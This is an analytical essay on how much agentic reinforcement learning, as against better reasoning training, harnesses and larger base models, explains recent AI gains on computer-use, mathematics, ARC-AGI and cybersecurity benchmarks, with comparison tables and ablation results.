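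About three quarters of the 2-point gain from the ordinary reward came from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles, where the score rose from 43.7% to 54.2%. Scores on the two AIME competitions fell slightly, from about 19% to between 17% and 18%. With rewards for each move, one AIME score rose by about 3 points and the other barely changed. The mixed runs also had more training data, and no run had an equal amount of extra mathematics, so some of the average gain might have come from additional practice of any kind.

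These experiments used simple environments and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so they can't rule out larger effects in frontier models. If the effects are also small there, agentic RL explains little of the recent improvement on exam questions, and most of the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to come from better text-only reasoning, larger base models or longer answers.

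## Computer use: training on simulated websites and desktops

Computer use is the skill one would most expect to require agentic RL, because pretraining barely covers working through a screen, mouse and keyboard. Coding agents work mostly in text, and their base models were trained on a great deal of code.

The standard test is OSWorld (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can reset to a saved state. The model receives an instruction and a screenshot, sometimes with an accessibility tree (a text outline of the buttons and menus on the screen). It replies with an action such as click(300, 540), which clicks at those pixel coordinates, and then receives a new screenshot. When the model stops, a script inspects the machine. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script checks whether any remain in the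 browser's stored data. This setup is level 4 on the scale of agency.

Epoch AI notes that only the final state counts, not how the agent reached it. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes those by saying so. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore score about 8%.

Pretraining data includes many things that people made on computers, but few records of the screens and clicks involved in making them. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) says that such records are much rarer than mathematics or code, and that most public ones leave out the person's reasoning. The company installed recording software on annotators' own computers and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, and novices worked out unfamiliar ones by trial and error.

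Like Ross's recordings of his driving, these demonstrations show few of the mistakes a model would make. So ByteDance also had the model propose each action on a live machine while a person accepted or replaced it. Before any RL, this gave the model examples of what to do after its own errors.

### Scores on three versions of OSWorld

In 2024, the best model completed 12.2% of OSWorld's 369 tasks, while people completed 72.4%. Models often clicked in the wrong place, repeated actions or failed to cope with unexpected windows.

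XLANG Lab, which maintains the OSWorld benchmark, released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. According to Epoch AI, this release changed most of the instructions and grading functions, and later updates changed another 10% of the instructions. Scores from before and after July 2025 are therefore not strictly comparable.

In June 2026, the group released a separate and much harder benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026). It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original tasks. In one task, the agent files an expense claim by matching receipts with bank records, and has to revise the claim when a new email arrives. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent must pass all of a task's checkpoints to complete it fully, while the partial score gives credit for each one passed.

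The Verified scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* for Claude Sonnet 4, *OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) for Sonnet 4.5, *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and XLANG Lab for Opus 4.8.

| Version | Agent | Success rate or full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Best model in April 2024 | 12.2% | – |
| Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | – |
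| Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | – |
| Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9% | – |
| Verified | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | – |
| Verified | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | – |
| 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |

ByteDance lists a score of 42.9% for an o3-based version of OpenAI's computer-using agent, close to Claude Sonnet 4's, but doesn't specify the version of OSWorld. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score on the offline set of OSWorld 2.0, so the nearest comparison is Opus 4.8's 54.8%, not its 20.6%. Even that comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

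Scores also depend on the number of steps allowed. Yutori lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 20 points below its score in the table.

### Building copies of websites

Laboratories train agents on copies of websites because live sites are poorly suited to RL. Wang and colleagues point out that live sites require logins, limit how often a visitor can act, and can't be reset to the same state for each attempt. Some sites also block agents.

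Kourabi and Patel report that suppliers hire developers to copy sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, often for about $20,000 per site, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copies to train ChatGPT Agent. Suppliers also copy workplace software such as Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. An interviewee told Barber and Denain that a high-quality copy of a product like Slack can cost about $300,000.

One copy can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often supports only one. A $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks costs $1,000 per task, not including the cost of writing the tasks and graders. A researcher at one laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to produce buggy websites that are useless for training.

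AI agents can also build copies that are good enough to produce gains in training. For CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues had one agent study a real product and write a specification, another write the code, and a third test every button and report faults until the copy matched the specification. This produced 94 web applications, which they combined with 16 real desktop programs. Software can load any starting data into a copy, so the same mail program can begin with an empty inbox or a backlog of messages about a deadline. Each attempt has its own data, so many agents can practise at once.

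The researchers also automated the writing of graders. For each task, one agent builds the starting state and an example of the finished state. Another agent writes the grader without access to the first agent's scripts, so that the grader checks the result rather than the first agent's method. The grader must tell the two states apart. The researchers then filter the tasks using votes by language models and trial attempts. This process yielded 32,112 tasks.

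### What RL adds to imitation

OS-Helix is an open agent that can use the mouse and keyboard or run code directly. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then ran RL on live virtual machines. They also tested each stage without the other, on OSWorld-Verified:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.5% |
| RL only | 48.2% |
| SFT only | 62.8% |
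| SFT, then RL | 66.4% |

SFT accounts for about four fifths of the gain. RL adds 1.7 points when applied to the original model and 3.7 when applied after SFT. Within three attempts, the agent solved 76.4% of tasks after SFT and RL, compared with 70.9% after SFT alone. This is some evidence that RL did more than make the agent reliable at tasks it could already do.

Even the 3.7 points depended on a change to the algorithm. In the standard version, actions with more tokens have more influence on part of the update. If an attempt contains nine clicks of 20 tokens each and one script of 420 tokens, the script is a tenth of the actions but 70% of the tokens. With the standard algorithm, the agent increasingly wrote code where it had previously clicked, and its score fell to 60.5%. Giving every action equal weight prevented this.

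The gain from SFT also depended on the teacher. Yang and colleagues compared training on two teachers' attempts at the same 800 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts raised the score to 58.8%, while the weaker Kimi K2.5's raised it to 54.0%. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic has long prioritized computer use when buying environments, so it probably trained Sonnet 4.6 partly by agentic RL. As with Kimi-Dev, much of the student model's skill may have come indirectly from another laboratory's RL.

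CUA-Gym reports nearly the opposite result. Wang and colleagues began with a short round of SFT on 3,578 successful attempts, also by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen3.5-35B's score went from 54.5% to about 53% after SFT, then rose to 62.1% after RL. On the larger Qwen3.5-397B, SFT and RL together raised the score from 62.2% to 72.6%.

Differences in testing may explain some of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues measured the same Qwen3.5-35B at 39.2% with mouse and keyboard, and 42.8% when it could also run code. Their SFT raised it to 57.3%, less than 3 points above the score Wang and colleagues list for the untrained model. Some of that gain may have come from the model learning to work in a harness that didn't originally suit it.

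RL raised UI-TARS-2's score from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld, a test of phone use. These gains are probably smaller than RL's full contribution. ByteDance trained in cycles, adding the latest RL model's successful attempts to the SFT data for the next cycle. It measured the gains in the final cycle, when the SFT model had already learned from earlier RL.

RL may matter more when an agent moves to unfamiliar software. All of OS-Helix's desktop training was on Linux. On WindowsAgentArena, a Windows benchmark, SFT raised its score by only 1.5 points, and RL added another 5.9. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) has a similar result. On tasks like those in training, the agent already matched its teacher after SFT, and RL added nothing. On other benchmarks, it solved a net 93 more tasks than the original model after SFT, and a net 129 more than the original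 after RL.

But this kind of transfer isn't guaranteed. In *ComputerSD* (2026), ordinary GRPO raised the scores of two 8-billion-parameter agents by 7.7 and 4.9 points on the task categories used in training, but lowered both agents' scores by 1.4 points on categories left out.

### Why computer use lagged behind coding

Frontier models were clearly worse at computer use than at coding in 2025. ByteDance lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.9% on OSWorld. GPT-5 had a time horizon of over two hours that summer on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, yet leading agents failed about half of a set of desktop tasks that typically take a person two minutes.

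The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers an explanation in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). He argues that a task must have a result that software can check and must also be "grindable", meaning that many agents can attempt it in parallel from an identical starting point. A laboratory can give a thousand agents copies of the same code repository, but it can't send them all through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Copied websites solve this problem, but he considers them too labour-intensive to build at scale. He expects rapid progress once AI can write accurate copies.

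The way RL works supports this argument, because if an online shop's stock changes between the attempts that GRPO compares, a difference in reward may reflect the change in stock rather than the agent's actions. The high prices of good copies of websites also suggest that environments for repeatable practice were scarce.

CUA-Gym shows that repeatable practice helps. Wang and colleagues trained the smaller model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, and results improved with each larger set, with no sign of levelling off at 12,000. This doesn't prove that a shortage of practice caused the lag, because more practice could help whatever the cause. The gains from practice on copies carried over only partly to other sites. On WebArena, a test on websites not used in training, the two models gained 3.7 and 2.0 points, compared with 7.6 and 10.4 on OSWorld-Verified.

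Dwarkesh Patel also mentions the shortage of visual data in pretraining. This explanation fits the failures of 2024, when models often couldn't find the right place to click, better than those of 2026. On OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab found that agents usually handled individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed instead of asking the user, and didn't check their work. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from or repairing mistakes.

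Agents may forget constraints because their context is limited and screenshots take up a lot of it. Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that a longer history and sharper images improved scores. OS-Helix still keeps at most eight past screenshots. None of the models in XLANG Lab's comparison by task length completed any of the longest OSWorld 2.0 tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes. But a model trained mostly on short tasks might forget constraints even with unlimited context, so these results don't show whether limited context or training on short tasks is the cause. Giving the agent more steps isn't enough, since GPT-5.5 scored about the same with a limit of 150 steps as with 500.

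General improvement in the underlying models explains some of the recent catching up. Qwen3.5-397B scored 62.2% before any CUA-Gym training, about the same as the smaller Qwen model scored after it. But Alibaba may already have trained its released models on computer use, so the larger model's score doesn't show what pretraining alone can achieve. The larger model also gained more from CUA-Gym, which suggests that RL helps more when the starting model is stronger.

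General improvement in coding also helps with computer use, because agents can often write code instead of working through the screen. OS-Helix's score after SFT falls from 62.8% to 52.1% when it can't run code. On OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and programming interfaces. Some of the progress in computer use may therefore come from training in repositories and terminals, where agents could already practice repeatable tasks cheaply.

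## Mathematics and puzzles: gains on tasks that need no environment

If agentic RL had produced all the progress since 2024, models should have improved less at problems that need only thought than at work in repositories and browsers. Mathematics is a good test because a model can write a proof without running a command or opening a page. A problem posed without tools is therefore at level 0 on the scale of agency, and practice with an environment should help little directly.

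### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each to write full proofs for six problems. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five problems with proofs written in ordinary language. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal.

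A year earlier, two specialised Google DeepMind systems had scored 28 points. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that experts first had to translate those problems into formal languages such as Lean, and that the systems computed for two to three days. The models available to the public in 2025 did much worse. *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the best of them in a test by the website MathArena.ai, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

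Google DeepMind disclosed a little about how it prepared its winning model. Luong and Lockhart say the model was trained with new RL techniques that use more multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, and was given access to a collection of good solutions and some general hints in its instructions. It also used "parallel thinking", exploring several solutions at once and combining them.

OpenAI's researchers give more credit to a new kind of RL. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown describe general-purpose techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. Software can instantly check an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999, but an Olympiad proof runs to several pages and can take an expert hours to grade. OpenAI hasn't explained how it scored proofs during training. If the team's account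 is right, the advance came from extending RL to work that software can't easily grade, which changes the grading method and doesn't require an environment.

Both laboratories also used a lot of inference compute. Brown told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI's parallel computation had a "multi-agent component", but wouldn't describe it. Copies of a model that exchange text receive no outside information, so the task stays at level 0, but the exchange can raise the score without changing the weights. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) relays a claim that outsiders got the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the problems by leading it through many extra steps. The post's author didn't check the solutions. If they are correct, the procedure rather than the training could account for much of the gap between 13 and 35 points.

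The same post quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned against comparing such results with one another or with students' scores. A team of students would do far better if its leader let the members work together, gave them hints or submitted only their best attempt. Google gave its model hints, and both laboratories ran attempts in parallel. IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs but didn't validate the system that produced them, and OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its model's proofs. These are good reasons not to read "gold medal" too literally, but they weaken the evidence about agentic RL less, because none of this help gave the models an environment to act in. Brown wrote that OpenAI's model used no tools and retrieved no documents.

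### A reported link to OpenAI's coding agents

A model can solve a problem without tools and still owe some of its ability to earlier training as an agent. Kourabi and Patel suggest this about OpenAI's Olympiad model when they call it "a version of GPT-5.1 Codex Max", which is a coding agent, but they give no source.

The dates allow only a loose version of the claim. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) appeared in November, four months after the Olympiad, and doesn't mention the contest. Codex-Max could have descended from the Olympiad model, or the two could share an ancestor. But OpenAI recommends Codex-Max only for agentic coding, whereas its researcher Jerry Tworek described the Olympiad model as general. When asked whether it would be released as a specialist, he said that OpenAI had never released a narrowly focused model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises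 a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*.

There is better evidence for a weaker link between the proofs and agentic RL. According to The Decoder, Tworek said that the Olympiad model, ChatGPT agent (which operates a browser) and OpenAI's entry in a programming contest all came from the same RL system. This could mean that they shared weights, or only that OpenAI used the same algorithms and software on different tasks. Hsu told Sequoia Capital that everyone at OpenAI uses the same infrastructure, which fits the second reading. Only shared weights would make the proofs depend on agentic RL.

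Tworek added that ChatGPT agent had an older base model than the Olympiad model. This seems to conflict with Kourabi and Patel's account, because they also say that o1, o3 and the whole GPT-5 series use GPT-4o's base. ChatGPT agent came out between o3 and GPT-5, so it probably has that base too. If so, the Olympiad model has a newer base and couldn't belong to the GPT-5 series, which includes Codex-Max. The two accounts are compatible if Tworek was counting a further round of mid-training as a new base.

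In the November announcement, OpenAI described the reasoning model underlying Codex-Max as "trained on agentic tasks across software engineering, math, research, and more". So by late 2025 OpenAI was including mathematics in agentic training, though mathematics doesn't require such training. Later OpenAI models may therefore have learned some of their mathematics by using tools, even if they write proofs without them.

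### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Google's AI co-mathematician reached 48% in May 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

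The 97.6% score comes from a different set of problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 with 43 problems instead of the original 50. The revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for a correct solution if the official answer is wrong, so some of the rise from 48% to 97.6% may come from the corrections. The rise from 5% to 48% happened before the corrections, so they can't explain it.

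FrontierMath is also a weaker test of reasoning without tools than the Olympiad. Its problems have definite answers, and a system that can run Python may find the answer by working through small cases, which would put the attempt at level 2. It is unclear from the three percentages how much each system relied on tools or on several agents working together. The 48% also belongs to a system built to assist mathematicians, while Astra is a general model.

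Even with generous allowance for all this, mathematics didn't lag behind computer use, where the scores of Anthropic's models on OSWorld-Verified nearly doubled over roughly the same period. Percentages on different benchmarks aren't exactly comparable, but these two records give no reason to think that laboratories improved their models mainly by training them on agentic tasks.

### Open problems and the October manuscripts

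In July 2025, Wei still saw a large gap between contests and research. He told Sequoia Capital that an Olympiad problem takes a gifted student about an hour and a half, while a research result takes perhaps 1,500 hours. He thought the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions each with a million-dollar prize, were "still very far away".

OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them 14 months later. Earlier, in May 2026, an unreleased model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten more open problems. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that an internal version of Astra found the ten solutions with about $2,000 worth of tokens and that people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts.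 In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, an unreleased model worked on the problem for about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying the result took another 17 hours.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI used one fixed procedure for most of the problems, with exceptions that included a result on the Riemann zeta function whose write-up a person edited.

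If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of those posed. This isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked for the failures to be published too. A list of the problems each model fails would serve open science and also help attribute gains to their causes, because it would show where a change in training had made a difference.

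Press accounts of the release describe how OpenAI ran the model but not how the company trained it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the company hasn't named the model or published its prompts. Three hours of computation could be one very long chain of thought, many attempts in parallel, or an agent that tests conjectures by writing programs. The first two would be level 0 and the third level 2. A proof search guided by error messages from Lean would also be level 2.

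Outside checks have been mixed. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. The company also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, perhaps serious ones, in the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

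Lean also checks only what the code states. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. On 26 October, the company claimed progress on another Millennium problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it is withholding that 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it.

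How much of the result came from the model is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, allege that OpenAI gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If they are right, part of that result can't be credited to either kind of RL.

Meta's results are more modest, but the known details of its set-up are more informative. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) mentions Meta's statement that its Muse Spark model helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. A model can evidently contribute to research without an elaborate agent harness, although the mathematicians could do some of a harness's work by reading each answer and deciding what to ask next.

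### Static puzzles and unknown games

The ARC-AGI benchmarks allow a sharper comparison, because the ARC Prize Foundation makes both static and interactive versions. In ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. These puzzles are level 0 because the solver has all the information it needs from the start.

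ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver in an unfamiliar game without instructions. The solver has to try actions to find out what they do and what counts as winning, which makes this a level 4 task. People can solve all of the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, skill at static puzzles turned out to be almost no help. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1. Its preview version scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which made it the best model in the first edition. The scores then rose very quickly:

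| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March (revised in April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The near-zero scores in March are the best evidence in this area for treating interaction as a separate skill. Laboratories had spent more than a year improving reasoning, and their models could infer a rule from examples almost perfectly, but they made almost no progress when they had to discover one by acting. A burst of agentic RL on similar games could explain the rapid rise afterwards, but so could larger base models or better handling of long histories.

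The last two rows come from the same model on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report, treats the Standard harness as the fair basis for comparing laboratories. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The weights are identical, so training can't explain the 37.2-point gap between the scores.

That gap is larger than the 32.5 points between Opus 5's score and Astra's on the Standard harness. More than half of the nearly 70-point difference between Opus 5's 30.16% and Astra's 99.9% therefore came from the harness, but someone who saw only those two scores would credit all of it to a better model. Clearing its context gave DeepSeek V3.2 a smaller gain of the same kind on BrowseComp.

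Training may still account for part of the 37.2-point gain. OpenAI trained Codex-Max to work across several context windows by "compaction", in which the model prunes its history and keeps what matters. If OpenAI trained Astra in a similar way, Astra can use that skill in the Provider Adapter harness but not in the Standard harness. Suppose a model without such training would gain only 5 points from the same change of harness. Then about 32 of Astra's 37 points would depend on having both the training and the harness. Testing this would require running a model without that training in both harnesses.

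### Using a model as an agent and training it as one

These cases involve two separate questions, one about what a model does when people use it and one about how it was trained. All four combinations occur among the models discussed so far:

| | Used without tools | Used as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **No agentic RL disclosed** | R1 on AIME | GPT-4 in AutoGPT; o1 on METR's tasks |
| **Agentic RL disclosed** | DeepSeek V3.2 on AIME | codex-1 in a code repository |

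OpenAI's Olympiad model belongs in the left-hand column, but its row is unknown. Even the column is uncertain for the model behind the manuscripts. A tool-free proof or a high score in an unknown game isn't enough to establish how a model was trained.

The type of problem also doesn't show whether a gain came from agentic RL, because developers can turn almost any problem into agent training. Competitive programming resembles mathematics because a contestant can solve a problem by thinking and submit one program. But *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest system made of separate modules that propose ideas, write solutions and generate tests, and the system was trained with agentic RL. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had previously placed eighth against human competitors, though not under live conditions. For GrandCode, at least, the type of training is known, so readers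 can tell which row of the table applies.

DeepSeek's Speciale, trained only on reasoning data, remains the best public evidence that contest mathematics with short answers doesn't need agentic RL. Agent tasks may still be useful for research, where an agent might test a conjecture on thousands of cases before trying to prove it.

Without more disclosure, outsiders can't determine what produced some of the frontier models' gains. They can't tell whether practice on agent tasks improved OpenAI's proofs, or whether RL on hard-to-verify problems would have produced them alone. Only an ablation that left out the agent tasks could settle this. Outsiders also lack the scores for the base model before and after each stage, which they would need to divide Astra's rise on FrontierMath between a better base model and more RL. No one outside OpenAI knows whether Astra had practised on games similar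 to those in ARC-AGI-3, so its score there could reflect either a general ability to explore or training for that kind of test.

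## Gemini 3, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5: the return of larger base models

In 2025, GPT-4.5's weak results in mathematics suggested that a larger base model helped little without reasoning RL. But within about a year, three models made pretraining a plausible source of progress again: Google's Gemini 3 (November 2025), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (both April 2026). Analysts or journalists attribute each model's gains at least partly to a larger or newly trained base. All three also went through post-training, so their results don't isolate the base model's contribution.

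### Google's account of Gemini 3

When Gemini 3 came out, Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He described the jump from Gemini 2.5 as the biggest Google had seen, with "no walls in sight", according to *Gemini 3 Proves Pretraining Scaling Laws Intact*, an investor's essay. The essay takes this as proof that pretraining scaling laws still hold, but Vinyals didn't say how much each stage contributed.

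Better pretraining doesn't require a larger model. The investor's essay puts both Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 at one trillion parameters, without giving a source. *Evidence that Gemini 3 is very large* (Kellogg, 2025) argues that Gemini 3 is much bigger. It cites the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which found that larger open models tend to be more accurate on its knowledge test. Gemini 3 Pro did very well on that test, which suggests that it is large, but factual recall doesn't depend only on size. DeepSeek's V4-Flash base, for example, recalled more facts than the V3.2 base, which has more than twice as many parameters.

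Kellogg also passes on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a new major version number means a roughly tenfold increase in scale, while a minor one means more RL. If "scale" refers to computation, Google could have got much of the increase by training on more data, so the two accounts of Gemini 3's size might not conflict.

Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google used less than 5% as much computation to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it. They think Google used more to post-train Gemini 3, but still little compared with other laboratories. If they are right, Gemini 3 is the best example of a frontier model that improved mostly through pretraining. But post-training can have a large effect even when it uses little computation. R1's training added only about 5% to the computation used to train V3, and raised the AIME 2024 score from 39% to 80%.

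### GPT-5.5 and its reported new base

The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* is the main public source for the claim in its title, and it doesn't attribute the claim to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* quotes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman calling the model "a new class of intelligence", but doesn't report him saying anything about a new base model.

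GPT-5.5 costs customers about twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, which is consistent with a larger model. Larger models are usually slower, but OpenAI says GPT-5.5 takes no longer per token than GPT-5.4. Newer chips could explain the lack of a slowdown, so the speed doesn't rule out a larger base model.

OpenAI reported these scores at launch:

| Test | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 82.7% |
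| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 58.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 78.7% |
| GDPval (office work in 44 occupations) | 84.9% |
| τ²-bench Telecom (customer service) | 98.0% |

According to The Next Web, OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on all of these while using fewer tokens, but the article doesn't give GPT-5.4's scores. GPT-5.5 may use fewer tokens because a better base model needs less written reasoning, or because RL taught it to be brief.

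GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score is no higher than the 60.1% that Kimi K2.7 Code scored before Surge AI's extra RL, although the harnesses may differ. A new base model evidently didn't put GPT-5.5 ahead of a well-trained open agent on every kind of software task.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's index

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages but describes the training in a few sentences. Anthropic pretrained the model on internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then gave it "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". The company also mentions screening RL transcripts, so RL was clearly part of the training. It doesn't disclose the model's size, its training compute or what the RL tasks were.

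Anthropic measures progress on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it fits to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Like Epoch AI, Anthropic fits two joined lines to its record-setting models. The slope of the later line is between 1.86 and 4.3 times that of the earlier one, depending on where the lines meet.

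*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on this jump, gives the slopes behind those ratios. If the bend is at Claude Opus 4.5, progress rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it is at Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, progress rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. That last slope depends on a single new model, so it is weak evidence of a lasting rate.

Mythos Preview's distance from the earlier trend is easier to interpret. According to a later Anthropic statement, quoted in a reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the trend up to Opus 4.6 was 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At that rate, gaining 5.8 points would take about five months (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6, and the trend would have added 2.3 points in that time. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, Mythos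 Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, which matches the essay's estimate from Anthropic's chart.

The size of the jump is quite uncertain. Most of the benchmarks are too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic says that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could make the jump look larger or smaller. The writer Ramez Naam converted the score to Epoch AI's public scale, with help from a Claude model, and got a less impressive result. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that his chart has the wrong score for at least one older model, Claude 3 Opus. It acknowledges that Anthropic may tune its models more for its internal tests than for public ones, which would inflate the jump, but points out that Mythos Preview still beats the trend of Anthropic's earlier models on the same index.

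Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, doubts that the jump was broad. In a comment quoted in *Claude Mythos #3*, he says that Mythos is "tuned to particular things" and isn't even better at biology than its predecessor. The post considers Mythos Preview a substantial general advance, though it acknowledges that the model doesn't lead on every test. One external test outside cybersecurity gives this view some support. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 found two. But the testers warned that the project's results were unusually easy to check, so RL may have prepared the model well for this kind of work.

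Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, and keeps the details secret. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks larger or better pretraining was a substantial cause, and guesses that Anthropic used about 10^27 operations to train Mythos. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that this would be close to the industry's long-term trend in computation, though it could still be a large step for Anthropic. Leaked information also placed Mythos in a new tier above Opus. These explanations can overlap, because the unnamed advances could have been in pretraining, in RL, or in getting a larger training run to work.

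### The cyber results

Mythos Preview improved most visibly at cybersecurity. Finding a weakness in software is one skill, and writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the weakness, is another. Mythos Preview's lead is clearest at exploits. These results come from Anthropic and from Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*:

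| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known weaknesses | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Open-source programs: complete takeovers | 0 | 10 |

Small gains at each step probably don't explain the Firefox result, although they can add up to a large gain on a long task. If both models had 250 attempts, as in Anthropic's formal version of the test, their success rates were about 0.8% and 72%. For an exploit that takes ten independent steps, the chance of getting each step right would have to rise from 62% to 97%, which means the chance of an error would fall from 38% to 3%.

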